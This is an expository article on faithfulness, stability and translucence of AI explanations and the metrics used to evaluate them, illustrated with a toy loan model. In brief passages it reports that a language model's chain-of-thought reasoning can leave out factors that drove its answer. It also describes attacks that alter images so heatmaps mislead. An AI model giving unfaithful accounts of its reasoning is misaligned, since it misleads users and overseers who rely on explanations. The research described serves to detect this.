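# Faithfulness, stability and translucence of AI explanations, and how each is measured

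## What the three properties are and the two ways of measuring them

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research that tries to show people why an AI model gave a particular output. Most modern models are neural networks with millions of learned parameters or more, and a loan officer or radiologist would learn nothing from reading those parameters. Researchers therefore build explainers, which are methods or systems that take a model, usually with one input and one output, and produce an account that a person can follow. That person is called the explainee.

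Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, point out that an explanation only approximates the model's reasoning, so by definition it loses information and will be wrong for some inputs. Three properties describe how serious this problem is. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. Stability is how little the explanation changes when something irrelevant changes. Translucence is how clearly the explanation shows its limits.

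An invented loan model is simple enough to check explanations against by hand:

score = 0.6 × max(income, savings) + 0.3 × credit history

Here max(income, savings) is the larger of the two, so the smaller one has no effect on the score. Each feature runs on a scale where 1 is typical and 0 is the baseline, the neutral value that an explainer substitutes for a feature to "remove" it. Nobody can read off what a large neural network does the way they can with this model, so evaluators have to rely on indirect tests, as Sun (2026) stresses in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*.

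### Four forms of explanation

A feature attribution gives each input feature a score for its influence on the output. For the loan model, that would be one score each for income, savings and credit history. A rationale picks out part of the input as the basis for the output, such as "income and credit history", or a few highlighted words when the input is a text.

A surrogate model is a simple model that imitates the complex one and serves as its explanation. LIME, a widely used explainer, fits a surrogate to the model's behaviour around a single prediction. A surrogate for the loan model might be a weighted sum of the three features, with no max in it. Unlike a list of attribution scores, a surrogate makes its own predictions, which evaluators can compare directly with the model's.

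A self-explanation is a language model's written account of its own answer. The model may write it afterwards as a justification, or beforehand as step-by-step reasoning, known as chain of thought. Sun describes a shift in recent research from highlighting input words towards these freer forms, which are easier to read but harder to check. An evaluator can delete a highlighted word from the input and see how the output changes, but a sentence of free text may not correspond to anything in the input.

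### Faithfulness, stability and translucence

In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) drew twelve criteria for a good explanation from the literature and defined each in one sentence that survey participants could understand. They define an explanation as faithful if it is "truthful to how the AI gives recommendations". Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) warn in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that unfaithful explanations lead people to draw wrong conclusions about the model and then act on them. For example, if an applicant's income is well above her savings and her explanation lists low savings as the reason for a poor score, she may spend a year saving, but her score won't change unless her savings overtake her income.

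An explanation can be faithful in this sense without being complete. Liao and colleagues treat completeness as a separate criterion, so an explanation that mentions only credit history can be faithful even if it leaves out income and savings. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and complain that researchers keep using counterexamples to show that one explainer after another is unfaithful, which is easy and not very informative. They would rather know whether an explainer is faithful enough to be useful for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs.

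Liao and colleagues call an explanation stable if it "remains consistent for similar cases I ask about". People tend to apply an explanation of one case to similar cases, and they will often be wrong to do so if explanations are unstable. Attackers can also exploit instability to mislead people. Subhash and colleagues describe attacks that imperceptibly alter a medical image so that the explanation points away from the tumour while the model's output stays the same.

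Explanations can shift without an attack. In *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration trained a model to find lesions in synthetic mammograms and used two explainers to draw heatmaps of the image regions behind its output. When they varied the X-ray dose and rotated the images, the heatmaps shifted noticeably while the model's accuracy held steady. A radiologist would be right to worry about that, but the model could have stayed accurate while relying on different pixels, so some of the shift may have been faithful.

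Researchers disagree about how stability relates to faithfulness. Pinto and Paquette (2024), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, call stability a prerequisite for faithfulness because an erratic explanation is unlikely to reflect the model's internal state. Liao and colleagues note that the two can conflict when the model's own decisions are unstable. The loan model suggests that they can conflict even when its decisions are stable. Two applicants might have almost identical finances, one with income slightly above savings and the other with savings slightly above income. Their scores are nearly the same, but the model computes one from income and the other from savings, so a faithful explanation has to switch between them. Calling stability a prerequisite is therefore too strong unless the model treats the two cases alike. Subhash and colleagues distinguish how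 sensitive the model is to its input from how sensitive the explanation is, which is useful here because an explanation that changes more than the model does is itself at fault.

A translucent explanation is "transparent about its limitations, for example, the conditions for it to hold". Liao and colleagues took the idea partly from Sokol and Flach (2019), who ask in *Explainability Fact Sheets* that an explanation come with the conditions it needs, its known oddities and its similarities to other cases, so that the people who receive it can judge how far to generalise. Suppose the applicant with the high income is correctly told that her savings played no part in her score. If she then tells her brother, who has large savings and a small income, that savings don't count, she misleads him, because her explanation left out the condition that income must be larger than savings.

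Translucence concerns the limits of the explanation, not the model's uncertainty. Liao and colleagues list communicating the model's uncertainty as a separate criterion, and a model can be very sure of an output even when the explanation for it is unreliable. (Translucency, an older term for how far an explainer looks inside the model, is a different concept.) Faithfulness and stability affect whether the explainee understands the model accurately, while translucence affects whether she can see the limits of that understanding. The people Liao and colleagues surveyed rated translucence second only to faithfulness.

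### Clashing names

XAI papers often use the same few words for different properties. Faithfulness is also called fidelity, soundness or descriptive accuracy, and Jacovi and Goldberg found papers that discussed it under accountability, trustworthiness and even robustness. Sokol and Flach use fidelity more broadly, to cover both soundness and completeness. The terms for stability are even less consistent, and recent work such as *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) has added more.

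| Work | Word | What it means there |
|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | stability | Similar cases get similar explanations |
| Subhash and colleagues | robustness, sensitivity | How much the explanation changes when the input changes |
| Lago and colleagues | consistency | Explanations stay similar under small changes such as noise or rotation |
| Sokol and Flach | consistency | Similar data points get similar explanations, and one data point gets comparable explanations from different models |
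| Sokol and Flach | stability | The explainer gives the same result each time it runs on the same input |
| *How can we trust opaque systems?* | robustness | Different explainers with the same goal agree about one model, and give distinct explanations for distinct models |

Sensitivity is also measured in the opposite direction from the other labels, so high sensitivity means low stability. It is safest to look at what the researchers varied and what they compared, and to ignore the label.

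### Faithful or merely convincing

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to people, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that she takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because an implausible one might have made her suspicious. The loan model offers a milder example. An explanation in which income and savings both raised the score fits what most people expect of a lender, but it is false.

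Language models are very good at producing plausible text. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) defines a plausible explanation as one "coherent with human reasoning and understanding" and cites evidence that people may over-rely on such explanations even when they are wrong. *State over Tokens* (2025) cites studies in which a model's written reasoning left out factors that had affected its answer, although such reasoning often reads like a logical derivation.

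Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should never ask people to judge whether an explanation is faithful. Someone who knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation, so such ratings can only capture plausibility. They are just as wary of the argument that an explanation must be faithful because it helps people do their job. Their counterexample is a fictional explainer that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked.

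When an explanation looks odd, such as a heatmap that highlights the corner of an image, the explainer may have failed, or the model may really have used the corner. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) observe in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of evaluation metrics, that people cannot confidently tell which has happened. Pinto and Paquette see some value in odd explanations, because one that is faithful but implausible is evidence of a problem with the model, which may have picked up noise in its training data. An evaluation that rewarded plausibility would discard this evidence.

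Plausibility can sometimes be measured without human raters. Lago and colleagues computed it by measuring how much each heatmap overlapped with the known position of the lesion. This measure still depends on a human idea of which part of the image the model should use.

### Computed measures and human measures

Liao and colleagues divide their criteria into two groups. Model-intrinsic properties depend on the explanation and the model, and researchers can usually compute them without human participants. Faithfulness and stability are the standard examples. Human-centred properties depend on how the person receiving the explanation perceives or understands it, so researchers measure them with questionnaires or by observing behaviour, such as how quickly and correctly people answer questions about the model. Examples are comprehensibility and coherence with what the person already knows.

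Computed measures take few resources to run, and there are many of them. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications on such metrics and sorted their contents into 41 groups. They regard studies with people as the gold standard for testing whether explanations help anyone, but insist that faithfulness needs a separate, computed test.

Liao and colleagues say that the division is not clean. Compactness, meaning that an explanation does not overwhelm the reader, is about human perception, but counting "information units" gives a rough computed substitute. Sokol and Flach list soundness among their usability requirements, alongside properties that depend wholly on the explainee, but suggest calculating it by comparing the model's outputs with the surrogate's.

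Some tests with people also provide information about the model. In forward simulation, participants see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. Pinto and Paquette are using this to evaluate a neural network that detects when students "game" an algebra tutoring program. Participants compare a grid of five consecutive student actions with the patterns the network has learned, then decide whether the network would flag the student. They need an explanation that is both accurate and intelligible to do well, so Pinto and Paquette treat the success rate as a measure of both. This does not break Jacovi and Goldberg's rule, because nobody rates the explanation. However, a poor result could be due to an unfaithful explanation or a confusing one, and it is impossible to tell which from the success rate alone. A good result does not guarantee much understanding either, because participants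 can match patterns without grasping what the model is for if the model is simple enough.

Translucence needs both kinds of measurement. The limits that an explanation states must be true of the model. Anyone can check whether savings start to count once they exceed income by running the loan model on a few applicants. The explainee must also understand those limits, and computation cannot establish that a particular applicant noticed the condition and knows that it covers her brother. Lago and colleagues propose a reporting card for medical explainers with an entry for limitations and known failure cases, which a doctor might not understand even if it is accurate. They put this entry in the descriptive half of the card, apart from the four criteria that they measure.

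A property is also different from any metric for it. Liao and colleagues separate the construct (what to evaluate) from the method (how to measure it), and one construct can have several metrics. For stability, one metric takes the largest change in the explanation across all nearby inputs, and another takes the average change. An explainer that is stable except at a few isolated points will score badly on the maximum and well on the average, and both scores are correct.

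Measurements of faithfulness are more prone to error because the model's real reasoning is not available for comparison. Sun describes every faithfulness metric as a proxy with its own assumptions, and considers it still unclear whether current metrics for free-text explanations capture faithfulness, only consistency between a model's outputs, or something narrower.

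## Measuring faithfulness by changing the input

Most faithfulness measures compare an explanation with the model's behaviour. The evaluator changes the input, runs the model again and checks whether the output changes as expected from the explanation. For example, if the explanation of a loan decision lists income as a factor, lowering the applicant's income should lower her score. Some measures change the features slightly, while others replace them with a baseline or remove them one after another. On the loan model, the choice of method is enough to reverse the ranking of two explanations.

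### Agreement between a surrogate and the model

A surrogate makes its own predictions, so it is the easiest kind of explanation to test. The evaluator needs the model, the surrogate and a set of inputs, usually from the neighbourhood of the case in question. She runs both on every input and averages the differences. Subhash and colleagues give the general form:

disagreement = average over inputs x of L(model(x), surrogate(x))

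L is a loss, meaning any measure of how far apart two outputs are, such as their squared difference, and lower values are better. Subhash and colleagues point out that nothing in the formula is specific to explanations, so any standard way of comparing two functions works.

In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) needed a version that doctors and students could read at a glance. Their "F-score" is the share of points in the neighbourhood where the surrogate and the model give the same output, or outputs that differ by less than a tolerance the user chooses. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

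The surrogate 0.3 × income + 0.3 × savings + 0.3 × credit history differs from the loan model by 0.3 times the gap between income and savings, so it matches the model when income and savings are equal and gets worse as they move apart. With a tolerance of 0.05, the surrogate agrees with the model on about 97% of points if income and savings each vary evenly and independently by up to 0.1 around the typical value of 1. If they vary by up to 0.5, it agrees on about 31%. An F-score therefore means little unless it is reported with the neighbourhood and the tolerance.

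Measuring agreement can reveal that the surrogate wrongly includes or omits a feature, because either mistake makes some of its outputs wrong. The score does not show which feature is at fault, and the test only works if the neighbourhood varies the features separately. If every test applicant's income equalled their savings, the surrogate 0.6 × savings + 0.3 × credit history would match the model perfectly, and the evaluator would not discover that income was missing.

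### Infidelity

A feature attribution is only a list of scores, but each score implies a prediction. If income has a score of 0.3, lowering income by 0.1 should lower the output by 0.03. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, built a measure on this idea. The evaluator supplies the model f, an input x, the attribution Φ and a distribution of perturbations I, where each perturbation lists the amounts to subtract from the features. For every perturbation she computes two numbers. The predicted change, I·Φ, multiplies each feature's score by the amount subtracted and adds up the results. The actual change is f(x) − f(x − I). Infidelity is the average squared gap between them:

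infidelity = average over I of [I·Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I))]²

Lower infidelity is better, and 0 means that the attribution predicted every change exactly. Infidelity rises when the score is too high for an irrelevant feature or too low for an influential one.

Suppose an applicant has an income of 1.01, savings of 1 and a credit history of 1. The gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each feature at this point, is (0.6, 0, 0.3) because income is slightly larger than savings. An averaged attribution of (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) instead divides the 0.6 equally between income and savings. The evaluator lowers either income or savings by 0.1, with equal probability.

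Lowering income to 0.91 makes savings the larger of the two, so the score falls by only 0.006, from 0.906 to 0.9. The gradient implies a drop of 0.06, and the averaged attribution implies 0.03. Lowering savings doesn't change the score, as the gradient implies, but the averaged attribution again implies a drop of 0.03. With steps of 0.005, income remains the larger, and lowering it reduces the score by 0.003. This is the drop the gradient implies and twice what the averaged attribution implies.

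| Attribution | Infidelity, steps of 0.1 | Infidelity, steps of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (0.6, 0, 0.3) | 0.00146 | 0 |
| Averaged (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.00074 | 0.00000225 |

The averaged attribution has lower infidelity than the gradient for large steps but higher infidelity for small ones. Both results are correct, because the gradient describes the model up to the point where savings take over, and the averaged attribution is a better guide to changes that go past it. For steps of 0.1, (0.06, 0, 0.3) is better than either, with an infidelity of 0. The perturbations never change credit history, so changing its score from 0.3 to 300 would not affect any number in the table.

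Yeh and colleagues see this dependence on the perturbation as a strength, and prove that several well-known explainers are each optimal for some perturbation. The gradient is optimal for tiny steps in one feature at a time. Occlusion, which scores a feature by how much the output changes without it, is optimal, after rescaling, for setting one feature at a time to zero. Shapley values, which come from game theory and average a feature's contribution over the groups it could join, are optimal for removing groups of features with a particular weighting. A poor infidelity score may therefore only mean that the evaluator's perturbation does not suit the explainer.

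Their own results show how much the choice of perturbation matters. They designed an explainer called Square that minimises infidelity when the evaluator removes random square patches from an image. They argue that removing scattered pixels loses very little, because the surrounding pixels carry much the same information. When square patches were removed from images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, Square had an infidelity of 2.27, compared with 5.78 for the Shapley-based explainer SHAP and about 16 for the gradient. When they switched to the perturbation that matches SHAP, SHAP had the lowest infidelity.

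A small experiment with 16 people is better evidence, because the researchers knew what each model relied on. Every image showed a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. One model used only the picture and another only the caption, and participants had to work out from an explanation which of the two a model used. They were right 47% of the time with the gradient, which had an infidelity of 0.55, and 88% of the time with an attribution optimised to have an infidelity of 0. The perturbation removed one half of the image or the other, so it fitted the question participants had to answer. Evaluators rarely know in advance which perturbation will fit so well.

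### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

A rationale has no scores to multiply, so the evaluator removes it or keeps nothing else. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets with rationales marked by people, proposed one measure for each. The evaluator supplies the model, the text and the rationale. If m(x) is the probability that the model gives to its predicted class on the full text, then:

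comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without the rationale)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(the rationale alone)

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the model became less confident without the rationale. Low sufficiency is good, despite the name, because it measures how much confidence the model loses when given only the rationale. Subhash and colleagues sensibly rename it "(in)sufficiency". Either score is negative if the model becomes more confident when part of the input is removed.

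For a loan applicant with a value of 1 on every feature, the full score is 0.9. Removing a feature means setting it to 0.

| Rationale | Score without it | Comprehensiveness | Score with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Credit history | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Income and savings | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Income and credit history | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |

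Removing income doesn't change the score because savings take its place, so "credit history" is more comprehensive than "income". Keeping only income preserves more of the score than keeping only credit history, so "income" is more sufficient. The explanation in the last row is perfectly sufficient but no more comprehensive than "credit history" alone, because savings still take the place of income.

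DeYoung and colleagues intend comprehensiveness to show whether the rationale contains all the features needed for the prediction, but Subhash and colleagues classify it as a test for features wrongly included. The table supports DeYoung and colleagues, since "income" scores 0 only because it leaves out savings. Subhash and colleagues are right about a rationale that consists entirely of irrelevant features, because removing it would not change the prediction. But adding an irrelevant feature to a good rationale usually doesn't lower the score. Sufficiency also catches omissions but not irrelevant additions. A rationale that contains the whole input gets the best possible sufficiency score and, in the loan model, the best possible comprehensiveness score.

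Comparisons are only fair between rationales of similar length. To test an attribution, DeYoung and colleagues turn it into a rationale by taking the highest-scoring tokens (words or pieces of words). They take as many tokens as people marked on average in that dataset. Any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, so they also compute both measures for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and average the results.

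They report the same averages for random scores as a baseline. On movie reviews, LIME had a sufficiency of 0.093, compared with 0.330 for random scores. On e-SNLI, where the model judges how two sentences relate, LIME's sufficiency was 0.389, which was still better than the 0.487 for random scores. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, no explainer had a comprehensiveness above 0.03, so the measure was of little use for comparing them. Attention weights, which a model computes internally to set how much each token counts, were often more plausible than LIME's scores, meaning they agreed better with the human rationales. But they were less faithful, as measured by comprehensiveness, on nearly every dataset.

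### Deletion and insertion curves

Deletion and insertion test the whole order of importance, so they need no cut-off. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced them for images in *RISE* (2018) as an alternative to comparing heatmaps with boxes drawn by people, a comparison that cannot show what caused the model's decision. For deletion, the evaluator removes pixels from the full image, from the most important to the least, and plots the probability of the predicted class against the fraction of pixels removed. A small area under the curve is good, because it means the probability fell sharply early on. For insertion, she adds pixels to an empty image in the same order, and a large area is good.

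The procedure is easy to adapt to other outputs. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) applies it to models that find objects in a scene, replacing the class probability with the similarity between the original detection and the new output. However, scores from different papers may not be comparable, because evaluators stop at different points. According to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023), they usually change every pixel, but some stop after 3.6%, 30% or 50%.

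An explanation does badly on deletion mainly when it ranks unimportant features near the top, because removing them delays the fall in the output. It does badly on insertion mainly when it ranks necessary features near the bottom, because the output cannot recover until they are added. When features can substitute for one another, the same order can do well on one test and badly on the other. For the applicant with a value of 1 on every feature, the order income, credit history, savings produces outputs of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0 under deletion, and 0, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9 under insertion. If straight lines join the points, the area under the curve is 0.65 in both cases, which is the best insertion result and the worst deletion result possible for any order of the three features. Any order that puts credit history first or last gets 0.55 on both.

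Two papers argue that deletion is the better test. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) observes that deletion starts from the real image and stays close to it at first, while insertion starts from an unrelated black image. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) adds that the first few steps largely determine both scores, so insertion mostly tests how the model behaves near the black image. Preferring deletion favors both papers' own explainers, which compete with RISE, an explainer that does particularly well on insertion. In the second paper, RISE scored 0.546 on insertion for one network, and the paper's own explainer scored 0.370. Still, the point about blank images is sound, and it applies to some extent to every measure that removes features.

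### Unnatural inputs

Deleting words leaves broken sentences, and greying out pixels leaves grey patches that no camera would produce. The model learned from intact inputs, so its output on damaged ones may be erratic. When its confidence falls, the evaluator cannot tell whether the change removed a feature the model relied on or only made the input unlike the training data.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how serious this is in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They used ResNet-50, a common image classifier, which was right 76.68% of the time on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the mean colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new network trained on images with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was therefore still in the images, and the original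 network failed because it hadn't been trained on images like these.

In a second test, they generated data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and deliberately ranked the useless features as most important. Removing features in that order still made a linear model's accuracy fall quickly, so the worst possible explanation looked reasonably good.

Comparing each explainer with a random ranking, as DeYoung and colleagues do, solves part of the problem. If every removal did the same incidental damage, the damage would cancel out and the order of the explainers would not change. It does not cancel out if one explainer leaves a single large gap and another leaves thousands of tiny ones, because one pattern may disrupt the model much more than the other.

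With a more natural baseline, removing a feature can have no effect. In the loan model, replacing features with 1, the typical value, might seem more realistic than replacing them with 0, but it changes nothing for an applicant whose features are all 1 already, so every rationale for her score has a comprehensiveness of 0. Infidelity with very small steps mostly avoids unnatural inputs, since a slightly altered applicant is still believable, but it doesn't measure what would happen if a feature were absent.

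### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed to let a new model get used to the damage. Their procedure, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), has four steps:

1. Train a model, then use the explainer to score the pixels of every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring pixels with the mean colour. Do this separately for 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.
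3. For each level, train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat the training five times and average the results.

A sharper fall in accuracy indicates a better explainer. On the data with 16 features, ROAR correctly rated the reversed ranking as poor, because accuracy held steady until the evaluators began to remove the informative features.

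They tested 18 ways of estimating importance on three image datasets. The gradient and two popular refinements, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, did no better than random scores and often did worse. All three also failed to beat a simple edge detector that doesn't use the model. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which each combine 15 noisy estimates, did far better than everything else.

This retraining takes a lot of compute. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compares eight methods at five levels with three repeats, which requires 120 training runs, and reports ROAR only for CIFAR-10 because ImageNet would have required too much compute.

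A more basic difficulty is that the retrained network is not the model being explained. Suppose that applicants' incomes and savings are nearly always equal. A new model trained without income can use savings and do just as well. Income would then appear unimportant under ROAR, even if the original model had used nothing else. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and propose measuring at several levels of removal, because accuracy should fall sharply once the last redundant feature has gone. They also argue that if accuracy does drop, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model, though later work has cast doubt on this as well.

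### Holes that give away the answer, and blurred maps

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that the shape of the hole can reveal the class. They describe a model that detects whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explainer highlights the object, so ROAR removes it and leaves a hole on the same side. The retrained network can read the answer from the position of the hole, accuracy stays high, and the good explainer gets a bad score. In information-theoretic terms:

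class information in the altered image = information in the remaining pixels + information in the shape of the hole − correction

Only the remaining pixels should count. The correction cancels the hole's contribution if the hole is hard to detect, but disappears if the fill is as obvious as a uniform colour.

Their alternative, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), hides where pixels were removed by filling them in from their neighbours and adding some noise. With this method, they found that retraining made no significant difference to the results, so skipping it saves up to 99% of the computation. Rankings of explainers also became more consistent between tests that remove the most important pixels first and tests that remove the least important first.

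ROAD does not remove every bias. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, revised 2026), Song, Cha and Seo blurred finished heatmaps without using the model or the image. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, this blurring cannot add information about the model, so a better score afterwards cannot mean that the explanation has become more informative about it. Yet blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. Some of the differences were small, and the results for Grad-CAM, whose heatmaps are already coarse, were inconclusive.

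The likely cause is that neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information, so removing scattered pixels loses less than removing a solid block. Song and colleagues tested this on photographs of birds with two "explainers" that ignore the model. Accuracy after retraining was 71% when one removed a random half of the pixels, but 28% when the other removed a single random rectangle covering half of the image.

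Others had seen signs of this earlier. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that smoothing its own heatmaps brought their ROAR results up to the level of Grad-CAM. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread across the image. Part of the large lead of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad may be due to the shape of the regions they removed, although nobody has shown how much.

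Song and colleagues also give a counterexample to the argument that a drop in accuracy points to what the model used. An image has two pixels. The first always equals the correct label and the second is noise. A faithful explainer marks whichever pixel the model relies on, which is sometimes the second. A fixed rule that always marks the first pixel reveals nothing about the model, yet it gets the best possible ROAR score because removing that pixel destroys all information about the label. ROAR therefore rewards an explainer for finding pixels that are informative in the data, even if this particular model doesn't use them. An accurate model often does use the informative pixels, but an explanation matters most when the model doesn't, for instance when it relies on noise.

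Song and colleagues do not want researchers to abandon ROAR or ROAD. They recommend reporting each explainer's score together with how blurry its heatmaps are. They also note that the bias may be different in text or graphs, where they did not test it.

In *F-Fidelity* (2024), Zheng, Shirani and colleagues use a form of retraining that takes less computation. They fine-tune the model on inputs with random gaps, so that it can handle missing features without learning the pattern of gaps typical of any one explainer. In their experiments on images, time series and text, the resulting scores recovered a known ranking of explainers better than earlier measures did. The fine-tuned model still differs somewhat from the original, but less than a model trained from scratch on heavily damaged images.

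### How researchers use these measures now

The measures from 2018 and 2019 are still the standard ones. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, start from infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and prove that any two of them can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders, as happened with the loan model. They leave ROAR out of their framework because it changes the model as well as the input. Researchers still use ROAR, and Song and colleagues cite a recent example, a 2025 paper by Hong, Kim and colleagues on vision transformers, a type of image model.

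Tests of this kind are also moving from research into the production of explanations. Lenders in the United States must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure, proposed by an American bank, that ranks possible lists of reasons of a fixed length by their average contribution to the decision. It uses a form of Shapley value that depends on a baseline, so the choice of baseline affects the reasons applicants are given. Shanklin and colleagues also describe DeepFaith, a framework that combines ten faithfulness metrics and uses them to train an explainer. A high score on any of those metrics is weak evidence that such an explainer is faithful, because it was trained to score well on them. An evaluator would need a measure not used in training.

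A milder form of the same problem affects explainers for text. Sun describes a family of them that delete, mask or replace one token at a time and record how the output changes. Comprehensiveness is measured in nearly the same way, which gives these explainers an advantage over methods based on gradients or attention.

Sun also studies explanations that score pairs of tokens or longer spans, because scores for single words miss cases where two words matter together. In one fact-checking example, the name "Rodney" supports the prediction because it appears in both the claim and the evidence. Similarly, when income and savings are equal in the loan model, only removing both shows that the model depends on them.

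## Measuring faithfulness by changing the model itself

If an explanation describes how a model works, changing the model should change the explanation. If the lender changed the loan model's weights from 0.6 for income and 0.3 for credit history to 0.1 and 0.8, credit history would matter most for a typical applicant. An explainer that still ranked income first could not be describing the model. Retraining after feature removal also replaces the model, but only so that it can handle damaged inputs. The tests below change the model to check whether the explanation depends on it.

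### Random weights and shuffled labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) worried that researchers chose heatmap explainers by how good their heatmaps looked. An edge detector outlines the objects in an image without using any model, yet its output closely resembles the heatmaps of some popular explainers. Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests that an edge detector would fail.

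In the first test, the evaluator draws a heatmap for the trained model, replaces the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and draws the heatmap again. She repeats this layer by layer down the network until every layer is random, comparing each new heatmap with the original. A variant randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others intact. In the second test, she shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new model until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This model has learned nothing general about how images relate to labels, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a properly trained one.

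Adebayo and colleagues ran the tests on an ImageNet classifier and on smaller networks that recognise handwritten digits or clothing. The gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backprop and its combination with Grad-CAM failed the first test badly, because their heatmaps hardly changed even when every weight was random.

The result for Integrated Gradients depended on how they compared the heatmaps. After they had randomised many layers, a photographed bird was still recognisable in the heatmap, and the pixels ranked by the size of their scores stayed in a similar order. When they included the sign of each score, the correlation fell to zero almost at once. Integrated Gradients multiplies its estimates by the pixel values, so the image remains visible in the heatmap whatever the model does.

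Passing the test is weak evidence of faithfulness, because an explainer that printed random numbers would also pass. Adebayo and colleagues treated failure as more informative and concluded that explainers that fail cannot help anyone debug a model.

### Objections to the randomisation test

A handwritten digit is usually the only thing in its image, so even an untrained network may respond to it. If it does, faithful heatmaps for the trained and untrained networks would both highlight the digit. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore designed tasks for which the two heatmaps should differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name the one that belonged to a particular group of objects. In their examples, Guided Backprop highlighted only the espresso for the trained network and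 both photographs for the untrained one, so it passed the test. The gradient also passed. Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation must depend on the model, but they see no reason in these tests to prefer either explainer.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, also object to the measurement. A common way to compare heatmaps is SSIM, which measures how similar two images are in their local patterns. They prove that pure noise gets close to the best possible score on this test, because the noise in one heatmap is unrelated to the noise in the other. The gradient may have passed partly because its heatmaps are noisy in deep networks.

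They also show that randomising the top layers should leave some of the explanation unchanged. In the loan model, max(income, savings) could be the lower layer and the two weights the upper one. Savings have no effect for an applicant whose income is larger, whatever random weights replace 0.6 and 0.3, so a faithful explanation gives savings a score of 0 before and after randomisation. An explainer that changed this score would do better on the randomisation test but be less faithful. Guided Backprop clearly outperformed the gradient in a test that covered parts of the image with blurred patches, the reverse of the randomisation test's result.

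This second objection does not account for Guided Backprop's original result, because its heatmaps stayed the same even after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised the lower layers too. Yona and Greenfeld's objection might account for it. The test is most useful when the evaluator knows that the trained and random models should have different explanations. Binder and colleagues are right that it is a poor way to rank the explainers that pass.

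### Random baselines for learned features

Researchers have since applied the same idea to explainers that analyze a network's internals. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations (the numbers its parts compute for an input) as a combination of a few "features" from a very long list. Users hope each feature stands for one concept, such as legal language.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They had a separate language model describe each feature, then scored the description by how well it predicted where the feature was active. The scores were often similar for trained and random models, especially the larger ones. But in later layers, the trained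 models' features responded to a wider range of words, while the random models' features stayed tied to one word or a few.

Heap and colleagues say the autoencoders may have described the random networks faithfully, because even a random network passes on some of the structure of the text. So a high score doesn't show that a feature reflects anything the model learned.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the explainer instead of the model. They held parts of the autoencoder at or near random values and trained the rest. These partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. When the researchers used features to edit the model's behaviour, the partly random versions scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

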